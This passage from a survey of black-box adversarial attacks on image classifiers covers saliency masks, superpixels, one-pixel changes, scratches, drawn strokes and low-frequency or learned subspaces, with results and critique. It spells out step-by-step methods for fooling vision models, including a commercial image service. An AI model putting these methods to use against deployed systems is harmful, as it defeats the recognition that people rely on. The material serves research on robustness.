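Superpixel Attack changes nearly every value in the picture, including smooth areas such as sky, where people notice noise most easily. An obvious remedy is to leave the background unchanged. *Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that makes this look promising. A network recognised a photograph of a Siberian husky with 52% confidence. With the background removed, its confidence rose to 66%. Given only the background, the network's best guess was a cockatoo, and its confidence in the husky was 0.26%.

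*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images* (Dai, 2026) describes Saliency Attack, which first appeared in 2022 and imposes a hard restriction of this kind. The attack uses a separate neural network trained to find the main object in a picture, so it needs no access to the network under attack. The separate network combines coarse features, which locate the object, with fine ones, which trace its outline, and gives each pixel a score from 0 to 1. Pixels that score at least 0.1 form the mask, and the attack may change only those pixels.

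The exact mask had little effect on the success rate, which stayed between 89.6% and 93.9% across the two detectors and five thresholds (0.025 to 0.3) that Dai tried.

Inside the mask, the attack looks for the smallest area that will do:

1. It divides a 256×256 version of the picture into 16×16 blocks and discards everything outside the mask.
2. It tries +ε and −ε on each remaining block and ranks the blocks by their effect on the network's scores.
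3. It takes the best block, splits it into smaller ones, and tries flipping the sign of each. It repeats this with the best of the smaller blocks until it reaches a single pixel or stops making progress.
4. It then goes back to the next-best block. If it runs out of blocks, it starts again with a finer grid.

Most pixels inside the mask stay unchanged, whereas the Parsimonious attack has to choose +ε or −ε for every pixel. The mask covers about 35% of the picture on average, or about 90 blocks, so the first ranking alone takes around 180 queries.

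Dai tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with ε = 0.05, about 13 of 256 levels, and a limit of 10,000 queries. The comparison includes versions of Square Attack and the Parsimonious attack that can change only pixels inside the mask. These are the results for Inception v3.

| Attack | Success | Average queries | Share of picture changed | L2 | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 99.6% | 222 | 99.0% | 25.35 | 57.7 |
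| Square, inside mask | 96.0% | 576 | 34.3% | 14.56 | 38.7 |
| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 745 | 100% | 22.17 | 53.0 |
| Parsimonious, inside mask | 96.0% | 843 | 35.5% | 13.47 | 45.4 |
| Saliency | 92.4% | 1,947 | 3.4% | 3.63 | 12.6 |

MAD ("most apparent distortion") measures how visible the differences between two pictures are. In an earlier study, it matched human judges' opinions better than the L0, L2 and L∞ distances and several other measures. Lower scores mean less visible differences, and Dai treats 30 or less as practically invisible, a cut-off chosen by looking at a few example pictures rather than by testing people. By that standard, Saliency Attack produced an invisible adversarial image for 85.8% of the pictures, compared with 2.4% for Square Attack.

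Saliency Attack's success rate was 7 percentage points lower than Square Attack's, and it needed almost nine times as many queries. On ResNet-50, it succeeded on 97.2% of pictures with 676 queries, while Square Attack succeeded on all of them with 47. Saliency Attack's MAD on ResNet-50 was 24.5, about twice as high as on Inception v3, and only 67.3% of the pictures passed Dai's test for invisible changes.

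The changes were also harder for software to detect. A defence that compares the network's answers before and after simplifying the picture caught 21% of Saliency Attack's images and 48% of Square Attack's. A trained detector flagged 50% of Saliency Attack's images and 85% of Square Attack's. Dai likens the 50% to random guessing, which would be accurate only if the detector also flagged half of all unaltered pictures. The thesis does not report how many of those it flagged.

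### What the mask contributes

Most of the reduction in visibility in Saliency Attack comes from the block-by-block refinement, although the mask is the method's most distinctive part. Dai ran the same refinement on 1,000 pictures with the mask, without it, and with changes allowed only outside it.

| Where changes are allowed | Success | Average queries | Share of picture changed | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
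| Inside the mask | 93.6% | 1,958 | 3.8% | 12.9 |
| Anywhere | 95.5% | 2,563 | 4.2% | 16.4 |
| Outside the mask | 78.2% | 3,128 | 6.5% | 21.6 |

Without any mask, the attack still changed only 4.2% of the picture and had a MAD of 16.4, far below Square Attack's 57.7. Adding the mask reduced MAD by another 3.5 points and the number of queries by about a quarter, but it also lowered the success rate by 1.9 points. Some of the improvement may reflect easier pictures, because the averages cover only successful attacks and the masked attack may have failed on some of the hardest ones.

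The most surprising result is in the last row, where the attack fooled the network on 78% of pictures without changing the main object. Changes to the background can therefore fool a network even though, as the husky example shows, it may not need the background to recognise an object.

A mask doesn't always make an attack less visible. It lowered MAD for 94% of the pictures with Square Attack but for only 68% with the Parsimonious attack. The share of pictures on which the Parsimonious attack succeeded with a MAD below 30 fell from 14.8% to 12.6%.

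### Borrowing a mask from another network

The object detector marks what stands out in a picture, which may not be what the classifier relies on. To better estimate what the classifier relies on, Xiang and colleagues use a second classifier, VGG16, whose parameters they know. They apply Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of a picture support a network's answer. The activations in VGG16's last convolutional layer form a stack of small maps. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted maps together, and sets negative values to zero. The attack enlarges the result to the size of the picture and keeps the pixels whose scores are at least average.

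The second network also provides a starting point for the search. The attack takes up to five gradient steps against VGG16, changing only pixels inside the mask, and queries the real target after each step. If the target still gives the right answer, a black-box search continues from the altered picture. It can either estimate gradients by finite differences, or change pixels at random and combine the changes that work best.

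Xiang and colleagues tested these versions on 410 pictures collected from the web. The target was a ResNet-50 that returned only its top class and that class's probability.

| Search | Version | Average queries | Success | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | Whole picture | 35,770 | 100% | 8.7 |
| | Mask | 19,124 | 98.0% | 11.8 |
| | Mask and borrowed start | 8,377 | 99.5% | 11.1 |
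| Random search | Whole picture | 452 | 97.8% | 51.7 |
| | Mask | 405 | 97.8% | 44.9 |
| | Mask and borrowed start | 223 | 97.8% | 30.3 |

The mask nearly halved the work needed for gradient estimation, as expected, since the attack has fewer derivatives to estimate. It reduced the work for random search by only 10%, and most of random search's improvement came from the borrowed start. Random search turns pixels white, so needing fewer changes also made the result less visible. With gradient estimation, the local versions had slightly worse MAD scores than the attack on the whole picture.

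The borrowed start can increase MAD. Inception v3 takes 299×299 pictures and VGG16 takes 224×224, so the attack has to shrink each picture and enlarge it again, which alone produces a MAD of 8.5. Adding the borrowed start to gradient estimation on Inception v3 raised MAD from 6.7 to 29.2.

Xiang and colleagues also ran the kind of control experiment that is missing for SIFT keypoints. They attacked Inception v3 with random search inside the mask, outside it, and in randomly chosen areas. For animal pictures, the search succeeded 85.7% of the time inside the mask, 61.3% outside it, and 80% to 82% in random areas covering 20% to 80% of the picture. The location of the area therefore mattered, but its size made little difference. Searching inside the mask succeeded only slightly more often than searching random areas, but it took fewer queries than searching a random 40% of the picture, averaging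 549 instead of 799 on the pictures that both searches solved.

This approach assumes the attacker has a suitable second network, which makes it less strictly black-box than Saliency Attack. The second network doesn't have to be very accurate. In a test on telling cats from dogs, random search on the whole picture succeeded 99% of the time with 445 queries. The local attack succeeded 98% of the time with 204 queries when it used a second network that was trained on 100 pictures of each animal and was only 77% accurate. Its success fell to 79% when the second network was trained on 50 pictures of each and was barely better than guessing.

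### Ranking regions by hiding them

Another option is to use the target network itself to find which regions matter. In *SPARC*, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, Ho, Nguyen and Le do this with a superpixel attack. The attack divides the picture into superpixels with an algorithm called QuickShift, then hides random sets of them and queries the network each time. A region's importance is the network's average confidence in its original answer when that region is visible. If confidence averages 0.6 with a cat's face visible and 0.35 with a patch of grass visible, the face is more important.

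The attack divides an L1 budget of 20 among the regions in proportion to their importance and changes all pixels in a region equally. A region of 200 pixels with a tenth of the total importance gets a budget of 2, or 0.01 per pixel. The attack changes a few regions at a time, starting with the most important, and stops when the label changes. If that fails, it makes stronger changes to the top 5% of regions, with an L2 limit of 20.

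This is less strict than a fixed mask, because the initial pass can reach any region. But the attack can't vary the change within a region, and it depends on a rough ranking. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it fooled Inception v3 99.6% of the time with an average of 72 queries. That average includes the queries for the ranking, so the ranking must use a few dozen random masks at most.

The average L2 distance was 2.6, and most of it probably comes from the stronger second phase. Even if the attack used its entire L1 budget on one region of 400 pixels, the L2 distance would be only 1.

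Ho and colleagues report that Square Attack succeeded 92.9% of the time, with 1,100 queries and an L2 distance of 5. Andriushchenko and colleagues had published the same figures for Inception v3 under an L2 limit of 5. SPARC's limit in its second phase is four times as high, so the success rates are not directly comparable. Ho and colleagues give 87.2% for Superpixel Attack, which is almost exactly its result on the undefended ResNet-50 with 1,000 queries, so the figure may refer to a different network. They give 87.5% for Saliency Attack, below the 92.4% that Dai found.

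The restriction lowers the success rate more when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. SPARC then builds its changes from the differences between the original picture and pictures of the target class. It succeeded 65.7% of the time, with 1,614 queries and an average L2 distance of 0.48. BABIES-DCT, which changes the picture with wave patterns instead of regions, succeeded 99.2% of the time, but with 9,429 queries and an L2 distance of 12.

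SPARC's average distance for targeted attacks is less than a fifth of its average for untargeted ones, although reaching a chosen class is normally harder. This may be partly because the targeted average excludes the third of the pictures on which the attack failed, which probably needed the largest changes. The two versions also search differently, and the untargeted one may make larger changes than necessary.

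## Searching over a few drawn marks

Keypoints, superpixels and saliency masks all come from analysing the picture. An attacker can also make the search smaller without this analysis, by restricting every change to a simple shape such as a dot or a short bar. The search then only has to choose the few numbers that describe the whole perturbation.

### A single pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, took this idea to its limit. Their attack changes one pixel, so five numbers describe each candidate: two coordinates and the red, green and blue values. The attack is score-based and uses differential evolution, which improves a whole population of candidates at once. It starts with 400 random candidates. In each round it makes 400 new ones, each from three existing candidates a, b and c:

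new candidate = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

If a is in column 10, b in column 20 and c in column 14, the new candidate is in column 13. It replaces an existing candidate if it has a better score. As the population gathers around promising pixels, b and c get closer together and the steps become smaller. The attack runs for up to 100 rounds. (The paper prints b + c, which must be a mistake, because the values would then grow with every round.)

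On 32×32 photographs from CIFAR-10, the attack fooled three networks on 23%, 35% and 31% of the pictures. Su and colleagues also report rates of 64% to 73%, but on a version of the dataset that includes rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged copies. In that test, they also included pictures the networks already misclassified and counted any change in a network's answer as a success.

The attack succeeded less often on larger pictures. On ImageNet photographs resized to 227×227 pixels, it fooled AlexNet, an early network, on 16% of 150 pictures. Su and colleagues kept the same search settings, although these pictures have 50 times as many pixels. *GreedyPixel* reports a similar decline for its pixel-by-pixel search, because a limited number of queries can test only some of the pixels.

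Differential evolution hardly seems necessary for small pictures because the search space is so small. Trying every pixel of a 32×32 picture in the eight extreme colours would take 8,192 queries, while the attack averaged 12,400 to 20,000 on the damaged pictures. The exhaustive check would miss pixels that work only in an intermediate colour, but it would cover all the wrong classes at once. Checking a 227×227 picture this way would take about 412,000 queries, 16 times the attack's average of 25,600.

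Su and colleagues also tried random pixels in random colours. This fooled the three networks on 50%, 42% and 16% of the damaged pictures, compared with 69%, 73% and 64% for differential evolution. The paper gives the number of random tries per picture as 100 in one place and 80,000 in another, so it is hard to say how common successful pixels are. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* had already reported that testing a random fraction of the pixels is often enough to find one that changes the label.

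It is still unclear how well any of this applies to current networks. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies, most of which use small images and convolutional networks. Almost none report standard measurements for vision transformers.

### Patches, scratches and free pixels

An attacker who can change more than one pixel has to decide how to arrange them. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes two attacks that make random changes and keep those that help. Patch-RS changes one square patch, either moving it or repainting part of it at each step. For a 20×20 patch, it searches over 1,202 numbers, two for the position and 1,200 for the colours. The other changes a fixed number of pixels anywhere in the picture, swapping some of them for others at each step.

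Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scratches*, draw thin curves. Each is a Bézier curve defined by three points:

B(t) = (1 − t)²P₀ + 2t(1 − t)P₁ + t²P₂, with t running from 0 to 1

The curve starts at P₀, bends towards P₁ and ends at P₂. The three points take six numbers and the colour takes three, so nine numbers describe a scratch of any length. The table compares the methods on ResNet-50 with a limit of 10,000 queries. Giulivi and colleagues took the Patch-RS result from Croce and colleagues.

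| Change | Pixels allowed | Numbers to choose | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch (Patch-RS) | 400 | 1,202 | 79.5% |
| Three scratches | 399 | 27 | 97.9% |
| Free pixels | 400 | 2,000 | 99.9% |
| One scratch | 50 | 9 | 55.8% |
| Free pixels | 50 | 250 | 83.9% |

The scratch attack easily beat the patch attack while searching over far fewer numbers and using fewer queries. Its published average of 302 queries leaves out failures, but counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the average only to about 500, compared with 2,808 for Patch-RS.

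But free pixels had the highest success rate at both limits, despite having the most numbers to choose. In Croce and colleagues' own test, 50 free pixels left ResNet-50 wrong on 95.8% of pictures, compared with 39.6% for a version of JSMA that had access to the network's gradients. (Both figures include pictures that the network misclassified without an attack.)

Croce and colleagues offer a partial explanation, based on a linear classifier whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Suppose the attacker wants to change k of d inputs. Finding the best k would mean measuring all d, but a less than perfect choice is often good enough. If any k of the m most useful inputs will do, a search that swaps one input at a time needs, on average, fewer than

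(d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

queries. With d = 50,176, k = 50 and m = 5,000, that is about 3,000 queries, instead of more than 50,000 to measure every input. The search is cheap because so many combinations work, even though the space is large.

Using few numbers may still help by making better optimisers practical, since evolutionary optimisers generally work better with 27 numbers than with a thousand. With the same three scratches, random search succeeded on 83.6% of pictures, differential evolution on 93.9% and a neuro-genetic optimiser on 97.9%. Patch-RS also uses random search, so most of the scratches' 18-point lead over it seems to come from the optimiser.

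Scratches are also more practical than scattered pixels because someone could draw them on a real object. When Giulivi and colleagues confined the scratches to the surface of photographed traffic signs, the attack fooled the network on every picture, with a median of six queries.

### How STROKE builds a perturbation

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, use an even simpler mark, a filled rectangle at any angle. It has eight numbers: two for position, one each for angle, length and width, and three for colour. The main tests fix the length and width, which leaves six. An untargeted attack works as follows:

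1. It draws a random mark on the picture and queries the network, then tries another in its place, until it has tried 25. It keeps the one that leaves the network least confident in its original answer.
2. It adds more marks in the same way until they cover the permitted area.
3. It then removes the oldest mark, tries 25 random replacements, and puts the old mark back if none is better. It does the same for each of the other marks in turn, and then starts again.

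The attack stops as soon as the label changes. It never analyses the picture, and it chooses every position at random.

Two percent of a 224×224 picture is about 1,000 pixels. About 21 marks of 24×2 pixels, the size used in the untargeted tests at that setting, cover this area if none overlap. The search has to choose six numbers for each mark, or about 126 in total, and it chooses them one mark at a time. The picture itself has 150,528 numbers, roughly 1,200 times as many. Adding 21 marks takes 525 queries.

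### Simple marks against irregular patches

Gupta and colleagues tested STROKE on 500 ImageNet pictures. The main comparison was with *IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), an attack that searches jointly for the shape, position, number and colours of several irregular patches. IMPACT encodes these choices in fewer numbers, optimises them with differential evolution, then refines the colours. The table gives success rates with a limit of 10,000 queries. The IMPACT figures come from its own paper.

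| Network | Goal | STROKE, 1% area | IMPACT, 1% area | STROKE, 2% area | IMPACT, 2% area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any wrong class | 92.8% | 90.0% | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| VGG-16 | Any wrong class | 100% | 94.6% | 100% | 95.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Any wrong class | 95.8% | 88.4% | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Chosen class | 31.8% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 57.8% |
| VGG-16 | Chosen class | 71.8% | 27.6% | 80.0% | 35.4% |
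| ViT-B/16 | Chosen class | 69.6% | 30.6% | 70.8% | 48.2% |

Some of the untargeted gaps are too small to mean much, since Gupta and colleagues got 83.3% when they reran Patch-RS on ResNet-50 at 1% area, five points below the published figure. The targeted gaps are much larger. STROKE did far better on VGG-16 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, while IMPACT's irregular patches did better on ResNet-50. A simple search space can therefore beat a richer one at the same query limit, but not on every network.

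Gupta and colleagues used a larger search space for their targeted attack, the harder goal. Each mark is only six pixels long, so covering the permitted area takes about 84 marks, which means choosing about 500 numbers.

They also ran three of the attacks on the same pictures and hardware, with ResNet-50, any wrong class as the goal and 2% area.

| Attack | Success | Average queries | Seconds per picture |
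|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE was about 100 times as fast as IMPACT, although it made only 5% fewer queries. IMPACT must therefore spend nearly all its time on its own calculations rather than on running the network. The speedup matters to an engineer who tests a network on local hardware, but an attacker who pays a remote service for each query would save very little.

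### What the marks need

The exact shape of the marks made little difference. On ResNet-50, rectangles of 18×2 pixels succeeded on 99.4% of pictures, circles of about the same area on 96.8% and ellipses on about 95%. On ViT-B/16, circles did as well as rectangles and took 744 queries instead of 1,067. Colour mattered slightly more. When every 24×2 mark was white, which left only three numbers to choose per mark, success on ResNet-50 fell from 98.4% to 95.2%.

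Replacing marks helps most when the area is small. At 1% area on ResNet-50, the success rate rose from 64.0% with adding alone to 84.6% with replacement. Some of that gain may come from extra queries, since the version without replacement stops once its marks cover 1% of the picture, which takes only about 350 queries.

These results show that an attacker can search a small space successfully without image features. They leave open whether features would help, because Gupta and colleagues vary the marks' size, shape and colour but not the method for choosing their positions. Xiang and colleagues found that location matters, at least for animal pictures. An obvious next test would be to run STROKE with marks near keypoints or on the main object.

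### The loose area limit

STROKE's area limit applies to the average over a batch of pictures, not to each picture. The attack stops adding marks to a picture once it has fooled the network, but still counts that picture in the average. Suppose it has fooled the network on 400 of 500 pictures with marks that cover 0.5% of each. Marks could then cover 8% of each of the other 100 before the average reached 2%. The only other limit is a cap on the number of marks. Patch-RS uses a patch of fixed size, so none of its pictures can exceed the limit.

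This may have affected the perfect scores on VGG-16. At the 2% setting, the attack needed 176 queries on average, enough for about eight marks, which cover less than 0.8% of a picture. If all 500 pictures were in one batch, the average coverage never reached 2%, and the attack could keep adding marks to the hardest pictures until they reached the cap. The same is true at the 1% setting, where the average was 231 queries.

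Even within the limit, the marks are easy to see. At 2% they cover 20 times as many pixels as the strictest free-pixel attack changes, often in strong colours. Training a network to resist small changes gives little protection against the marks. STROKE succeeded on every picture against two networks trained this way, with 381 and 243 queries on average. It did worse against PatchGuard, a defence designed for patches, where it succeeded on 55.2% of pictures and averaged 4,817 queries.

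Very thin marks are easier to remove. Giulivi and colleagues replaced each pixel value with the median of the 3×3 block around it, which restored the correct label for 77% of the scratched pictures and lowered accuracy on unaltered ones by 3.7 points. A straight scratch one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a block, so the filter removes it. A mark two pixels wide fills six of the nine when the block is centered on the mark and away from its ends, so the filter would leave most of it.

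Gupta and colleagues also photographed adversarial images with a phone, always from 20 centimetres away and without tilting the phone. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% to 46%, while IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52%. IMPACT merges its changes into contiguous patches, which may survive being photographed better than thin bars.

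## Searching in low-frequency and learned subspaces

Dots, scratches and bars leave most of the picture unchanged. An attacker can also change every pixel and still search over few variables, if the perturbation is built from a limited set of patterns. The attacker chooses k numbers, and a fixed rule turns them into a full-size perturbation.

### From a few numbers to a whole picture

The simplest rule is linear. Let v be the list of k numbers and δ the perturbation, which has d dimensions. Then

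δ = Wv,

where W is a table with d rows and k columns. Each column is a pattern the size of the picture, and each number in v sets the strength of one pattern. The perturbations that these patterns can produce form a k-dimensional subspace. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, fill in W in three ways: by enlarging a small grid, by keeping broad cosine waves, and by extracting common patterns from another network's gradients.

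One simple way to enlarge a grid of two numbers to a row of four pixels is to copy each number to two neighbouring pixels. The numbers (3, −1) become the perturbation (3, 3, −1, −1), and the columns of W are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). QEBA interpolates between the numbers instead, which gives smoother patterns. Ilyas and colleagues enlarge a 50×50 colour grid, so they search 7,500 numbers instead of 150,528. Willmott and colleagues repeat a tile without enlarging it, although some papers call both enlarging a grid and repeating a tile "tiling".

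The second method uses the discrete cosine transform, the basis of JPEG compression. It rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, from a constant level to a rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. For a row of four pixels, the two broadest waves are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65). With strengths of 2 and 1, they add up to a gentle slope, (1.65, 1.27, 0.73, 0.35). The search keeps the two faster waves at zero strength, so it can't change one pixel alone. In a 224×224 colour picture, keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 28×28 waves per colour channel, or 2,352 numbers to search in total.

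A trained neural network, called a decoder, can replace W. It does not simply mix fixed patterns, so the perturbations it can produce generally form a curved set instead of a flat subspace.

### When a smaller space helps

A label-only attack can estimate a gradient at the boundary between two classes, where even a small nudge can change the label. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), makes use of this. It starts with any picture that the network assigns to a wrong class, and moves it towards the original by repeating three steps:

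1. It runs a binary search on the line between the current picture and the original, and stops just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. It adds small random perturbations to this picture and queries each result. It then averages the perturbations, with a plus sign for those that keep the wrong label and a minus sign for the others. The average is an estimate of the gradient.
3. It moves the picture in the estimated direction, further into the wrong class, which makes room for another binary search.

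QEBA draws the random perturbations in the second step from a subspace. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that, with B very small perturbations at right angles to one another, the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is

c × ρ × √(B / k).

A cosine similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The factor c is between 0.64 and 1, and ρ is the fraction of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace.

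With 100 queries and all 150,528 dimensions, the similarity between the estimated and true gradients is only about 0.02. In QEBA's experiments, a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions contained half of the gradient's length. Using a sixteenth of the dimensions multiplies the similarity by four, and capturing only half of the gradient's length divides it by two, so the similarity doubles to about 0.04. The paper gives 0.06, which is more than its own formula allows. Doubling the similarity without a subspace would take four times as many queries.

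A random subspace of the same size would contain only about a quarter of the gradient's length, which exactly cancels the gain from having fewer numbers to choose. A smaller subspace therefore helps only if the network is more sensitive to its patterns than to random ones.

*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this with NES, a score-based attack that estimates gradients from random directions. With a limit of 2,000 queries, NES alone fooled a ResNet-50 on 52.0% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Its success rate was 50.7% with random patterns and 79.2% with low-frequency waves. In the same test, the attack of Ilyas and colleagues succeeded 54.1% of the time without its enlarged grid, 74.7% with the grid and 78.3% with waves instead.

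Sharma, Ding and Brubaker examined the same question for white-box attacks in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), restricting perturbations to low, middle, high or randomly selected frequencies. High frequencies alone did not bring the benefit that low ones did, which again suggests that the choice of patterns matters, not just their number.

When HopSkipJump draws its nudges from a subspace, the final perturbation can still lie outside it, because the attack starts from the difference between two unrelated pictures. Each binary search shrinks that difference, and each move adds a mixture of the subspace's k patterns. The final perturbation is a faint remnant of the starting difference plus a mixture of those patterns, so the attack can reach k + 1 dimensions. The extra dimension guarantees an adversarial image, though perhaps a distant one, even if the subspace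 contains none.

### How few waves are enough

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, began by adding random noise to 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For a given L2 distance, the noise fooled a ResNet-50 most often when it used only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, and least often when it used all of them.

They then ran Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack in subspaces of different sizes. Because this attack follows exact gradients, its results are better evidence of what adversarial images a subspace contains than of how quickly a black-box search would find them.

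| Numbers to choose | Success | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100% | 0.000028 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 0.000069 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

With 2,352 numbers, the attack still succeeded on every picture, but the squared error was 2.5 times as high (about 1.6 times the L2 distance). With 147 numbers, it failed on almost half of the pictures.

For black-box attacks, the benefits of the smaller space usually outweigh this drawback. Guo, Frank and Weinberger restricted the boundary attack, a label-only random walk that keeps a step if the picture stays misclassified, to low frequencies. The restricted attack reached imperceptible changes after a median of about 1,000 queries, a quarter of what the unrestricted version needed. The same restriction made NES about twice as fast. The best range of frequencies differs from picture to picture, so the restricted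 boundary attack starts several runs with different ranges and repeatedly drops the least successful half. Smooth perturbations also survived defences such as JPEG compression, which mainly removes fine detail.

PPBA, an attack by Li, Ji and colleagues, uses 1,500 waves for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception v3. They chose these sizes by experiment and found that both very small and very large subspaces did worse. At each step, PPBA raises or lowers each wave's strength by a fixed amount or leaves it unchanged, and it keeps the combined change only if the correct class's lead over the other classes shrinks.

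It also records how often each choice has been part of a successful step. If raising a particular wave has worked in six of ten attempts, leaving it alone in three of ten and lowering it in one of ten, the next step has a 60% chance of raising it. The table shows success rates at an L2 limit of 5, with the average number of queries in brackets. Failures count as 2,000 queries.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
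|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 52.0% (1,521) | 60.7% (1,402) | 26.1% (1,777) |
| Ilyas and colleagues, with grid | 74.7% (970) | 78.6% (871) | 55.9% (1,274) |
| One wave at a time (SimBA-DCT) | 87.0% (779) | 88.5% (722) | 61.2% (1,181) |
| PPBA without its records | 82.9% (790) | 88.5% (663) | 62.1% (1,118) |
| PPBA | 84.8% (668) | 90.3% (548) | 65.3% (1,051) |

SimBA-DCT is a version of the short attack by Guo, Gardner and colleagues that uses cosine waves instead of single dimensions. On ResNet-50, it succeeded more often than PPBA but needed more queries. The records raised PPBA's success rate by two or three percentage points, so most of its lead over NES comes from the waves and the simple steps. PPBA also worked on Google's commercial image-recognition service, where it removed the top three labels from 84% of 50 pictures. Successful attacks took 314 queries on average.

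In PPBA's white-box test on ResNet-50, restricting the attack to low frequencies reduced the average L2 distance from 4.03 to 2.06. A restriction can't bring the nearest adversarial image any closer, because the unrestricted attack could have chosen the same perturbation. The unrestricted attack evidently missed much closer adversarial images. Li, Ji and colleagues call the result consistent with that of Guo, Frank and Weinberger, who found the opposite with an attack designed to minimise distance.

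### Starting from the picture's own frequencies

More recent work uses frequencies to decide where a search begins. DPAttack, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, is a label-only attack under an L∞ limit. Like SignHunter, it gives every dimension a plus or a minus sign and then improves the signs. It chooses the starting signs without any queries:

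1. It cuts the picture into small blocks, often 8×8 pixels, and applies the cosine transform to each.
2. For each frequency, it measures how much the wave's strength varies from block to block.
3. It draws random noise that varies by the same amount at each frequency, turns it back into pixels and keeps only the signs.

Low-frequency components usually vary most in photographs, so neighbouring pixels tend to get the same sign. On ResNet-50, the average L∞ distance to the boundary in the starting direction was 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA, the strongest competing method, which starts with a plus sign at every pixel.

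DPAttack then flips whole runs of identical signs, first in large groups and then in smaller ones. With blocks of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, an ImageNet picture has roughly 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 runs. The attack can split a run as a last resort, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues never saw this happen on ImageNet, so in practice the search there was restricted to flipping whole runs.

On 200 ImageNet pictures with a limit of 0.05, DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 55.0% within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA. Within 500 queries, the figures were 92.0% and 87.5%, and within 3,000 they were 100% and 99%. DPAttack's good start helps most when an attacker has very few queries. Against Google's service, DPAttack succeeded on every test picture with an average of 19 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53%.

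The evidence for the frequency statistics themselves is weaker. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in the picture, and report a strong correlation for both a vision transformer and ResNet-50. For brightness, however, it was 0.81 on the transformer and only 0.03 on ResNet-50. (ResNet-50's correlations for the two colour channels were above 0.9.)

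They also ran the same search on the transformer from different starting signs. With 500 queries, it succeeded on 85.5% of pictures when the signs came from the picture's frequencies and on 82.5% when they alternated in runs of fixed length, a difference of six pictures out of 200. Starting from random noise gave 70.5%, so having runs seems to matter more than matching the picture's statistics.

Other attackers still restrict their changes to low frequencies. *AdvSplat* (2026), which attacks models that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs, changes only the lowest frequencies in each block.

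### Searching through a trained decoder

Cosine waves are the same for every network and every kind of picture, whereas a decoder can learn from examples what adversarial perturbations look like. The decoder is usually the second half of a network called an autoencoder. The first half, the encoder, compresses a picture into a set of activations, and the decoder reconstructs the picture from them.

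*DifAttack* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trains an autoencoder to represent a picture with two sets of activations, one for its appearance and one for its effect on classifiers. The training data are pairs, each containing a photograph and an adversarial version of it made by a white-box attack on other networks. During training, the autoencoder combines each picture's appearance activations with the other's effect activations. The photograph's appearance and the adversarial version's effect should produce a picture that looks like the photograph and fools the networks, while the opposite combination should look like the adversarial version and fool none of them.

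To attack a new network, DifAttack keeps the appearance activations of the original photograph and varies the effect activations. It adds a perturbation to the photograph, encodes the result and takes only the effect activations from it. The decoder then combines the two sets of activations into a candidate picture. The perturbation has as many values as the photograph, so the attack still searches over 150,528 numbers, but the decoder makes more of the candidates useful.

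DifAttack is score-based. At an L∞ limit of 12/255, it made ResNet-18 assign a chosen wrong class to every test image, using an average of 1,901 queries. The most efficient competing method succeeded on 95.0% of images with 3,274 queries. When any wrong class counted as success, DifAttack needed 156 queries.

A version that divided the activations at random needed 2,324 queries and succeeded on 84%. It was also much worse at reconstructing pictures, with an error of 57 instead of 10. Some of its failures may therefore come from a poor decoder, so the comparison does not by itself show that separating appearance from effect is essential.

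These query counts do not include the preparation. For the ImageNet tests, Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained the autoencoder with three other networks that recognise the same 1,000 classes. The attack also worked with less suitable training material. Using an autoencoder and networks trained on CIFAR-10, they fooled a GoogLeNet trained on CIFAR-100, after they had removed ten overlapping classes. In that test, the attack took 146 queries on average, compared with 327 for the next most efficient method.

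### Do adversarial perturbations lie in a small subspace?

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) offers a theoretical reason for searching a small subspace. It takes the idea from LoRA, a method that fine-tunes large models with fewer resources by restricting the updates to small matrices.

Their argument treats the network as linear near the picture. Let m be the gap between the logit of the correct class and that of its closest rival. Let w be the rival's gradient minus the correct class's gradient. A perturbation δ then reduces the gap by w·δ, the sum of the products of matching entries, and the label changes once

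w·δ ≥ m.

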